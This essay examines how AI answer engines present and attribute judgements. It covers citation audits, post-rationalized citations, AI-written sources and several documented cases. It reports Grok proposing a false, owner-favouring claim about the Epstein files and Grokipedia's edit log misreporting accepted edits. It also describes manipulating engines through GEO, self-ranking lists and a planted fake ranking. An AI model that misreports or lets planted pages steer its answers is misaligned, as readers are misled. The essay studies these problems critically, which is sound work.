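If the sentence named its source, readers would not need the link to know whose judgement they were reading. In *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, Li and Sinnamon (2024) studied how two early engines, Bing Chat and Perplexity, made their answers sound authoritative. They entered 48 real search queries about climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media into both engines every day for a week in June 2023, then coded the 672 answers by hand.

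Bing Chat wrote as "I" in 81% of its answers. Perplexity used the third person in 86%, often crediting "search results" without naming anyone. In both engines, about 56% of answers appealed to unnamed authorities such as "experts" or "scientists", and about 53% named a specific one, such as NASA. (An answer could do both.) Around 81% of answers supported the view expressed or implied in the query.

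The engines also attributed some claims more readily than others. When asked for the pros and cons of vaccination, Perplexity tended to open the arguments in favour with plain statements ("vaccines can save...") and the arguments against with "some people". This is defensible for vaccines, because the scientific evidence strongly favours one side. In a dispute over values, the same habit unfairly favours one side. An engine might write, "The law protects tenants. Some people consider it an attack on small owners." Only the second sentence attributes its judgement, though vaguely, so only the landlords' view looks like an opinion. To detect this, an audit would have to check whether the engine attributes both sides' judgements equally often, not merely count attributions.

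Li and Sinnamon's systems are long gone, but recent ones still often leave their sources' names out of the text. For *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with web search switched on, about the subjects of 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026. Of the answers, 52% linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Gemini linked to Canadian news sites most often, in 69% of answers, and named a Canadian source least often, in 2%. ChatGPT did the reverse, with links in 29% and names in 54%. An audit that counted only links would therefore rank Gemini above ChatGPT, even though readers who never click would see a Canadian source named more often in ChatGPT's answers.

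When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74% (Grok) to 97% (Claude) of answers. Bridgman and Owen conclude that leaving names out is a design choice. They are probably right, but the question had already supplied the name, which makes naming look easier than it is. Naming the outlet also doesn't always identify who made the judgement. "According to CBC News, the programme has failed" would mislead readers if CBC had been quoting an opposition politician.

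The usability study by Venkit and colleagues looked at citations from the reader's side. Its 16 findings cover the text of the answers, the citations, the sources and the interface. All 21 participants complained of citations that didn't match the sources. Eighteen complained of claims without citations, and 15 complained that they had no idea why the engine had chosen those sources. Twelve had trouble with the citation format, including one who said that numbered references weren't used in their job or daily life.

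Nineteen participants also wanted more sources, at a time when the engines cited three per answer on average. In a 2026 audit of four engines, the average was higher, ranging from 7.3 for Gemini to 14.7 for ChatGPT. But more links don't necessarily mean more independent sources. Twelve of Venkit's participants noticed engines citing the same or nearly the same content under different numbers. If three websites reprint a lobby group's press release, an answer can cite all three for the group's verdict, which looks like agreement.

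### Citations that are correct but not the real source

Even when a cited page makes the same judgement as the answer, the engine may not have got the judgement from that page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also retrieved the page and the page influenced the statement. For example, a model may name Berlin as the capital of Germany from its training, then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. The paper calls this post-rationalization. The citation is correct, but the reader can't tell from it whether the model relied on the page.

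To look for it, they tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase for which it had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They added the phrase to a different passage, without any context that would make it evidence for the answer.
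4. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for the phrase.

When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was unrelated. The figure was 57% if the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it before, and 55% if it had cited the passage for something else.

The paper's summary overstates this result in saying that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, because the 57% is a share of passages the researchers had altered, not of ordinary citations. A careful reader might also see weak support in a passage about penguins with "Emperor penguin" added at the end. Wallat and colleagues tested one model, now an old one, and acknowledge assuming that the added words didn't change how it reached its answer. Still, the results suggest that a few matching words can be enough to attract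 a citation.

A citation can lead readers to attribute a model's own value judgement to the source it links to. Suppose a model has learned in training to regard rent control as harmful. It writes that the rent law "will leave fewer flats to let" and links to the landlords' association, which uses the same words. The reader attributes the view to the landlords, although the model would have expressed it without their page. Anyone who compared the answer with the page would count this as transfer, even though the model's judgement came from its training.

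Or suppose the newspaper had also quoted the union's phrase "a long-overdue protection", and the model took the phrase from the union's own page but linked to the newspaper. The citation might pass as correct because the phrase does appear in the newspaper, but the reader would see the newspaper's name beside the union's judgement.

Some designs make such mismatches more likely. Wallat and colleagues point out that if a system writes an answer first and looks for supporting pages afterwards, its citations cannot show what it used to write the answer. If Google still looks for supporting pages while it writes AI Overviews, some of the links may have this weakness, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

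### When the cited page was itself written by AI

Even a reader who opens the right page may find that no identifiable person wrote it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) entered 712 English queries about politics, health and the environment into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected 26,266 cited pages, extracted the text of 19,154, and ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram classified about 16% of those 19,154 pages as AI-generated.

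AI-generated pages made up 27.8% of the sources Copilot cited, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. Most of these pages came from sites the engines seldom cited, and the 25 most cited sites supplied only 2.9% of them. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the pages Pangram had flagged as AI-generated and found no disclosure of AI use.

The 16% is probably an underestimate, if the detector, Pangram, performed as it did in the team's checks. There it correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, but missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-written material. But a detector can't reliably tell a page that AI wrote from one that a person wrote and AI corrected. Some of the flagged pages were on Reddit or in the US government's archive of medical research papers, where a human author may well have had something to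 say.

AI-written pages can hide the origin of a judgement one step further. For example, a website might use AI to write a short guide to the rent law that draws on the union's page and calls the law "a long-overdue protection" without mentioning the union. An answer engine might then repeat the phrase and link to the guide. The citation would be correct, and also faithful, because the engine did use the guide. But a reader who followed the link would find the same phrase in the same neutral tone, with no sign that it began as a campaign slogan. Repeated paraphrasing may also make the judgement sound more certain, as it did in one test by Belem and colleagues.

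### Do readers follow the links?

Citations usually don't show readers whose judgement they are reading, because readers rarely click on them. For *Google users are less likely to click on links*, the Pew Research Center used browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

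Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and in 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one. The summaries may not have caused these differences, because Google shows summaries more often for longer searches and questions, and people who type a question may want only a short answer.

That problem doesn't affect the 1%, but the figure has other weaknesses. Pew reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and some summaries may have changed by then. It also counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary. The true rate could therefore be higher, but even three times as many clicks would leave 97% of visits without a click. Google has since redesigned its links, which may also have changed the rate.

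Google rejected Pew's study. A spokesperson quoted in PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* said it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent search traffic. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that total clicks from Google's search results to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year". Reid also argued, in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Google* report on the dispute, that clicks made after reading an AI response are more valuable because people make them to learn more. Pew stood by its findings and said they broadly matched independent studies by web analytics firms, according to a BBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*.

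This argument is mainly about how many visitors websites receive. Google could be right about the total and it might still matter little for attribution, since the number of clicks can stay the same while hardly anyone opens the source of a particular sentence. Most readers then see only what the link displays, which may be the publisher's name or just a numeral.

People report clicking through more often than Pew's data suggests. In 2025, a third told the Reuters Institute that they do so consistently. Both results could be accurate, because the survey counted people and Pew counted visits, but some respondents may also have overestimated how often they check. Chatbot users seem to check less. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports from the institute's 2026 survey that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news, while only 4% regularly click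 through. Part of the appeal is that readers don't have to deal with each source separately. The Reuters Institute found that 35% of those who use chatbots for news do so to compile stories from different outlets.

People open few of the sources an answer engine cites, even when they have been encouraged to click. In Venkit and colleagues' sessions, participants opened about one source per query with an answer engine, compared with nearly four with Google Search. Part of the gap arose because the answer engines displayed only about four sources on average.

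Participants also checked less when they agreed with the premise. They opened an average of 0.48 sources on debate questions worded to match their own opinion, compared with 1.72 when the wording went against it. The study had only 21 participants, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern is plausible. If an answer repeats a tenants' union's view that a rent law is a long-overdue protection, a landlord is more likely to open the link and see whose view it is than a tenant who already agrees.

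## Which cases have been documented?

Individual cases show details that averages leave out: the exact query, the page the engine drew on and the sentence it produced. They prove that something happens but not how often. People also go looking for them, and someone who tries fifty queries will probably publish the worst answer. Nobody in the cases below seems to have set out to influence an answer engine, though several of the sources were certainly written to influence people.

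### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, shortly after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". The overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. Readers traced this to an eleven-year-old Reddit comment that said the glue would give the sauce a "unique flavor". The overview repeated the quantity but left out the claim about flavour, which was the best clue that the comment was a joke.

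Google removed the answer. In a blog post at the end of the month, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that some overviews had featured sarcastic forum posts. She said Google had since limited the use of satire, and of users' posts where they could lead to misleading advice. But in June, The Verge reported that Google still recommended an eighth of a cup when users asked how much glue to put on a pizza. This time it cited an article by a journalist who had baked and eaten a glue pizza because of the first answer.

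This case fails the first condition for laundering. The overview presented the advice as its own, but it had not taken over anybody's judgement, because the commenter presumably didn't believe that glue belongs on pizza. The overview left out the context that made the comment a joke. Most people know not to eat glue, so the error was also easy to catch. A campaign group's verdict on a law is harder to catch because it can sound sensible.

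### National IQ figures

In October 2024, *Wired* reported on searches by Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate. Google's AI Overview answered "Pakistan IQ" with 80, "Kenya IQ" with 75.2 and "Sierra Leone IQ" with 45.07. The numbers came from a dataset by Richard Lynn, a British psychologist who argued for decades that races differ in inherited intelligence. *Wired* found that Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot also drew on Lynn's work.

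The last figure is hard to believe. Designers of IQ tests set the average of a reference population at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so 45.07 is more than three and a half standard deviations below the average. Only about one person in 8,000 in that population would score that low. If a dataset gives this as a national average, its samples or tests are probably flawed, and critics have found many problems with both. Lynn's estimate for Somalia came from young refugees in a Kenyan camp, and the one for Botswana came from 104 high-school students who spoke Tswana and took the test in English.

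The overview gave only a number and no opinion about Sierra Leoneans, but the number depends on Lynn's assumptions that one test measures the same thing everywhere and that a handful of schoolchildren or refugees can represent a nation. Its two decimal places make it look like an official statistic.

Whether this is laundering depends on how strictly the first condition is read. The answers gave the estimate without attribution, and a reader who had never heard of Lynn would have struggled to see what was in dispute. On the narrow definition this is transfer, because "45.07" is not a verdict in words. That definition looks too narrow here because, unlike the tenants' union's selection of facts, the figure appeared in a sentence that could have included its source. "Lynn estimated 45.07" would at least have given the reader a name to look up.

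Google told *Wired* that the overviews violated its policies and that it had removed them. It added that the web may not have much high-quality material for some queries, meaning that the searches fell into a data void. Microsoft pointed out that Copilot links to its sources.

### Transgender health

*Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries* (Beers, 2025) looks closely at three Google searches. It records the sources as well as the answers, which makes this case easier to check.

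| Query | In the AI Overview | Linked page |
|---|---|---|
| "long-term effects of transitioning" | Possible mood swings, anxiety and depression | "Transgender Interventions Harm Children", by the American College of Pediatricians |
| "how many trans people detransition" | The rate is thought to be low, but there is "no definitive consensus" | "Accurate Transition Regret and Detransition Rates Are Unknown", by the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine |
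| "is my child trans or confused" | "Don't rush to label your child as trans without seeking professional guidance" | "How to Love Your Gender-Confused Child", by Unleash the Gospel |

The American College of Pediatricians is a small campaigning group that opposes medical transition for children and parenthood for gay adults. It is easy to confuse with the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body. The overview toned down the group's verdict by turning "harm" into a list of possible effects, but it kept the group's selection of effects. The link showed the group's name, which would normally help readers trace a judgement, but here it could reassure readers who mistook the group for the Academy.

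The second answer comes closest to meeting all three conditions. "No definitive consensus" is a judgement about the state of the research. The page linked to that sentence makes this judgement in its title, but the overview presented it as Google's own. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM) campaigns on the subject, although its name suggests a learned society. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, has called it a "key hub of anti-LGBTQ+ pseudoscience".

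To see whether this was a fluke, Beers tried 20 more queries about how often people detransition. Google showed an overview for 18 of them, and every overview cited a source that SEGM was sponsoring or had sponsored. This is much better evidence than a single screenshot, though it covers one narrow question. Even "detransition rate" and "detransition rates" produced different percentages from different pages.

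SEGM influenced answers through journal articles as well as its blog. The overview on detransition cited three peer-reviewed articles, and SEGM had paid the fees that made two of them free to read. One argued that existing research on detransition was flawed, and the other that the detransition rate was higher than usually reported. Paying to remove a paywall may therefore give a paper more influence over answers, though SEGM may have just wanted people to read the articles.

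Beers's argument is weaker where it treats the rarity of detransition as settled and accuses Google's developers of manufacturing doubt. The Cass Review, which England's health service commissioned, concluded in 2024 that the share of people who detransition after hormone treatment is unknown because long-term follow-up studies are lacking. The review is controversial, but Google could have cited it for almost the same sentence, so showing that a judgement came from a campaign group does not show that it is wrong. The overview also began by giving the rate as low, so it did not simply repeat SEGM's view, and SEGM's supporters might call that opening the real slant. Naming SEGM in the sentence would have helped readers on either side.

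In the third answer, the engine left out most of one source's outlook. Six of the eight cited pages mostly supported children who identify as transgender, while the other two came from Christian organisations that oppose this. One of these, the Unleash the Gospel page, advised parents to find a therapist with a Christian perspective who would reverse the child's identification. The overview cited the page for advice to see "a therapist who specializes in gender identity issues". Beers objects that this makes the organisation's advice look harmless, and it does. But a parent who followed the overview might well end up with a therapist the page's author would have warned against. This is closer to a failure of claim fidelity than to laundering, because the answer omitted the page's central judgement and cited the page for advice it doesn't give.

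Beers acknowledges that the word "confused" in the query may also have helped bring up these pages, because supporters of transgender children rarely use it. The essay reports no reply from Google about the three answers and no correction.

### A complaint from the right

One can conclude little from a chatbot's answer without knowing its sources, as a conservative complaint shows. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test in which six chatbots were asked to rank the last five American presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three had put Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be breaking state law against deceptive business practices. The Verge noted that Microsoft received a letter even though its Copilot had declined to produce a ranking.

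Such a ranking is clearly a value judgement, although the user asked for one. But the letters include no evidence that it came from a particular page. The chatbots may have repeated a newspaper's verdict, which would be transfer, or they may have produced the ranking from their training without searching. The first condition for laundering is therefore unproven, and it would also be unproven if a left-wing critic published only a screenshot of an answer.

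Yang's count of news citations is better evidence for the broader conservative complaint that answer engines rarely use right-leaning sources. Elon Musk has made a similar complaint about Wikipedia and responded by building a replacement.

### Grokipedia's own sources

Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, all written by its language model, Grok. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk launches 'anti-woke' online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025), Musk had complained for years that Wikipedia unfairly passed on liberal viewpoints from established media.

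Grokipedia is meant to replace Wikipedia but borrows heavily from it. Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia's articles, which Wikipedia's licence allows, and added material from elsewhere on the web. Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Grokipedia thus resembles an answer engine that publishes one very long answer per subject. Judgements can pass from the web into Grokipedia and from there into other engines' answers.

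*What did Elon change?* (2025), the first full comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia, collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles within three days of the site's launch. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that over half of the entries largely followed Wikipedia. A smaller group, often on sensitive subjects, differed substantially and promoted a particular narrative. For example, Semafor reported that Wikipedia's introduction to George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, focused on the murder and the protests that followed, while Grokipedia's focused on his criminal record and "riots causing billions in property damage". A writer could produce either introduction using only accurate statements.

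Grokipedia also cites different sources than Wikipedia does. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes Indicator's finding that nearly 22% of the Grokipedia articles it examined relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia. But Wikipedia's editors drew up the blacklist, so Wikipedia was bound to do well, and Musk's complaint is that those editors trust the wrong sources. The comparison shows that Grokipedia doesn't follow the editors' standards, but it would take other evidence to show that those standards are better.

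Some of that evidence comes from people who read entries on subjects they knew well. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, found that Grokipedia's original entry about her said her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She traced the claim to Mike Benz, a critic of such research, and says it is false. If she is right, this is close to a complete case of laundering, because "censored" is a judgement from one party to a dispute and an encyclopedia stated it as fact. A reader who found Benz's name among the sources would still have needed to know that he was an opponent. DiResta is not a neutral witness here, and she also co-wrote two of the main reports on Grokipedia's later problems.

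Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who has long accused it of left-wing bias, traced several inaccuracies in its rival Grokipedia to bad sources. He concluded that the system lacked the human judgement to question them. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word entry on his career as a journalist, but thought that Grok had invented only seven of them. Wikipedia's article about him contained no errors and no criticism of his work. He also found that Grokipedia added context Wikipedia often lacks and can make one-sided articles more balanced.

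An owner's interests can also shape an entry without any outside source. On 31 January 2026, the day after a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was released, Grok proposed an addition to Musk's entry. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the new text would have said that the files had never mentioned Musk, although the latest batch mentioned him several times. Since the files contradicted the claim, it would have been Grok's own addition.

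### From Grokipedia into other engines

*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, an analysis by Ahrefs, which sells data to search marketers, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had 24,914,778, about 70 times as many. Wikipedia had 6.69 citations per page and Grokipedia 0.48. But people had barely started to use Grokipedia. Wikipedia had 1,615 times as much traffic, so relative to visits, the engines cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as they cited Wikipedia.

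Grokipedia accounts for a very small share of the engines' citations. The marketing firm Profound estimated that it supplied 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18. Ahrefs found it in only 567 AI Overviews at about the same time.

In January 2026, *The Guardian* put more than a dozen questions to ChatGPT, which cited Grokipedia nine times. It cited Grokipedia on fairly obscure subjects, such as Iranian institutions and the biography of the historian Richard Evans, but not when reporters asked about subjects on which Grokipedia was already notorious. This is to be expected, because Grokipedia has an article on nearly everything and may be one of the few sources that directly address a question on an obscure subject, whereas on a famous subject it competes with hundreds of good pages.

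In one answer, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia for a stronger claim about the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company than Wikipedia made. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of sources and viewpoints and shows them in its citations. That is a fair point about the third condition. Readers who know of Musk's project can learn a good deal from seeing "Grokipedia" beside a sentence, although others may notice only that the name ends like "Wikipedia". The examples were also mainly claims of fact. They show that Grokipedia's text can reach another engine's answer, but a complete case of laundering would require a slanted introduction, like the one on Floyd, to do the same.

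Grokipedia's influence may have peaked early. Stan Ventures (2026), a search-marketing firm, reported that by April the site ranked in Google's top three results for 7,103 search phrases, down from 25,172 at its height, and that ChatGPT had largely stopped citing it. The firm sells advice on such rankings, which is a reason for some caution about its explanations. If its figures are right, the 356,200 citations that Ahrefs had counted by March are a poor guide to Grokipedia's influence in the following months.

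### The encyclopedia that stopped

On 24 April 2026, Grokipedia apparently stopped updating its articles. Readers can suggest changes through a form, and Grok had typically accepted or rejected them within about three minutes. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) report finding suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks.

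To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested adding an uncontroversial fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other users had been waiting to add the same fact since the day after the sale. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months, with 13,002 suggestions still in the queue. To check whether Grok was still changing articles without recording it, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no differences in the text.

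The record of earlier edits had become unreliable too. Grok seems to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia on 14 March, so many suggestions no longer matched the passages they referred to. The log then showed accepted edits as rejected. For example, ten changes to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales were accepted in the launch week, but nine of them now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

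Readers can easily check an outdated fact about SpaceX elsewhere, but a contested judgement is harder to deal with because the usual remedy is for someone to object. A reader who thinks a Wikipedia article is unfair can change it or argue about it in public, and later readers can see the argument. During those months, objections on Grokipedia went into a queue that nobody was reading, and any engine that cited a disputed article would have passed on the disputed version. Klonick and DiResta point out that people who read such an answer may not know that it relies on Grokipedia, let alone that Grokipedia's articles were no longer being corrected. They count the halt, like the collapse in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit, as invisible source skew.

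xAI gave no public explanation. One frequent contributor wrote that a person he took to be on the xAI team had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair, who still considered the site a mess. In early November he described a second entry under his name, which combined his career with that of a baseball player called Bill Adair who died in 2002. It credited him with 19 years in the minor leagues, a spell as manager of the Chicago White Sox and a Pulitzer Prize.

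## Can interested parties place their own judgements in answers?

People discount a hotel's opinion of itself, so the hotel gains a lot if an answer engine repeats that opinion without naming the hotel as its source. Governments and campaign groups have the same incentive. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping pages so that answer engines quote them. It is named after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting pages to rank high in search results.

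### Does optimisation work?

The term "generative engine optimization" comes from *GEO* (2023), by Aggarwal and colleagues. They tested nine ways of rewriting pages and measured how much of the answer drew on each page and how near the top that material appeared. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), they found that adding citations, statistics and authoritative references made pages significantly more visible. On Perplexity, making the prose more fluent raised the average visibility score from 24.1 to 26.0.

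Some rewriting methods make a page seem better founded. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) includes two of these in its comparison. One replaces qualitative discussion with numbers wherever possible, and the other makes the style more persuasive and authoritative. Neither gives readers a better reason to agree with the page, but both would help its judgements get into answers if engines favour judgements that sound factual.

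But most GEO experiments give the engine a fixed set of pages that already includes the rewritten one. On the open web, the engine has to find the page first. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, followed 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, all to commercial questions about home internet or business software.

Consultants often advise publishers to add question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes, author details and structured data (labels that describe a page's content to software). Pages with these features had more citations than pages without them, but the advantage disappeared for all four when Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website. For question-and-answer blocks, the difference fell from 18.1% to −3.4% (not significant). Such blocks are more common on popular websites, which engines cite more often anyway.

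A close match between page and question did seem to help. A page whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to the questions had 15.5% more citations. Wan and colleagues similarly found that models tend to agree with text that resembles the question. But the page properties together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, whereas ChatGPT's own search results explained 32%. ChatGPT writes new searches for every answer, so publishers can't see what they are competing for, and success doesn't last. Only 14% of the differences in citations between a site's pages in one fortnight remained ten weeks later.

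Chen and Koudas used small models through the companies' programming interfaces, so the figures may differ for the versions most people use. They also cite a benchmark in which most GEO methods were useless or harmful, while ordinary search optimisation still worked. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) adds that ChatGPT may not cite a page even if the page appears in search results, and recommends retesting any strategy when the model changes.

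A famous brand name can help a company even when no page supports it, because the answer engine can add a judgement that its sources don't contain. ChatGPT had no supporting page for 46% of its brand mentions, and in controlled experiments brand names changed how it ranked products with identical facts. Decades of advertising may therefore help a company more than anything it now publishes for answer engines.

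Most of these measurements also cover only whether an engine cites a page, but an engine may cite a page and take little from it, as *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out. For commercial recommendations, *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) distinguishes three steps: the engine must retrieve a page that mentions the brand, include the brand in its answer, and then endorse it, which is the only step that places a judgement in the answer.

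### Companies that rank themselves first

Users ask for "the best X", which is a clear value judgement. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT called a product the best in 73% of answers that named a product, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also used the first person in 79% of these answers, Gemini in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. The audit's title quotes a first-person answer about a phone.

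Engines often find these verdicts in other people's rankings. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that "best X" lists made up 35.7% of citations to informative pages, which exclude homepages and product pages. Only 2.9% of all citations led to the website of the brand in question, while 75.2% led to other companies in its field. An answer about one firm's software may therefore rest largely on what its rivals have published.

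Some of those companies publish lists that put their own product first. In *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, a study for the marketing-data firm Ahrefs, Allsopp (2025) examined 26,283 source URLs from ChatGPT's answers. Recently updated "best" lists were the most prominent type of page, and some of them were self-promoting. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* looked at 232,000 citations of list articles about software from December 2025 to February 2026. About 11% of the citations were to lists in which a company ranked its own products. Peec AI gives averages of 3.6% for ChatGPT, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity. The rates stayed stable over the 12 weeks, with no visible trend towards the engines citing these lists less. The rates are probably lower in other fields, because Peec AI chose software for its abundance of self-promotion.

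An engine can cite such a list without adopting all of its judgements. Lily Ray, a specialist in search marketing, reports in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google's AI features may cite a company's list, leave that company out and recommend the competitors it ranked lower. If so, Google ignores the company's judgement of itself but still passes on its judgement of its competitors. This is a sensible way to use a biased list, since a company has little reason to flatter its competitors, but the company still chose which competitors to mention.

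A single page may be enough to place a judgement in answers when nobody else has written about the subject. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, with himself in first place. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he reported that both ChatGPT and Google had repeated his claim. After the story came out, Gizmodo found that Google was now answering that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating.

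Germain had filled a data void, a topic on which few or no other pages existed. "Best accounting software" has hundreds of competing pages, so his success is weak evidence about that market. A search for the best roofer in a small town is probably closer to his hot dog example, because few pages compete to answer it.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had very few readers. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

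NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argued in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network was really writing for AI systems. The report's best evidence of such a plan is a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives there. He said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan therefore had the idea, but the report doesn't say that he runs the network.

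NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review with *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which found a rate of 5% and blamed data voids for most of the problem.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published or tested | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
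| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45: each of 15 false claims in an innocent, a leading and a malicious version | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure details in Pravda stories |
| Answers | 450 | 416, because each chatbot got every prompt four times in each of two countries |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% (56 answers) | 8% (34 answers) |

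The two studies' figures for links are much closer than their figures for repeated claims, so they probably disagree partly because they define repeating differently. NewsGuard included answers that gave the false claim with only a caveat, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were also written as if by a user who wanted to produce misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its coding scheme.

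They attribute the links to data voids because only some kinds of prompt produced them. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 came from NewsGuard's specific prompts and 20 from the team's own prompts about obscure details. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. If the network had successfully "groomed" the chatbots, they argue, links to it would have appeared across all kinds of prompt.

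This doesn't quite follow, because a data void explains why a chatbot found the page but not why somebody wrote it. A campaign can also succeed even if it works only where it has no competition. Alyukov and colleagues admit they can't rule out deliberate use of data voids, but they argue that the network mass-translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whereas a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on neglected subjects. That's a good argument against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles may not need to target voids to fill them. The links also came almost entirely from Copilot, so the pattern may not hold for other chatbots.

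Both studies tested false statements of fact, such as a claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, so they provide less evidence about value judgements. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without using it to support a false claim, about a third presented it as part of a set of "conflicting reports". This neutral framing treated propaganda as one side of a debate, even though the chatbot hadn't endorsed it.

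### How often do answers cite state media?

Later audits have found anything from rare cases to rates above half, depending largely on the questions asked and the outlets counted. For *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state, though only two links led to the Pravda network. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. A user who asks for examples of Ukrainian war crimes has already partly selected what the answer will include.

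The highest figure comes from *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and 57% of the answers cited what FDD calls state-aligned propaganda. That figure depends heavily on how Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded broadcaster, is classified, because it was the third most cited source. FDD counts it as state-aligned and the BBC as independent. State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, also classes Al Jazeera as state-controlled, but it now puts Voice of America in the same category.

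Greene and Shapiro (2026) tested five models in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, using questions generated automatically from documented propaganda and news items. They found much lower rates of propaganda than the small studies suggest, especially for questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

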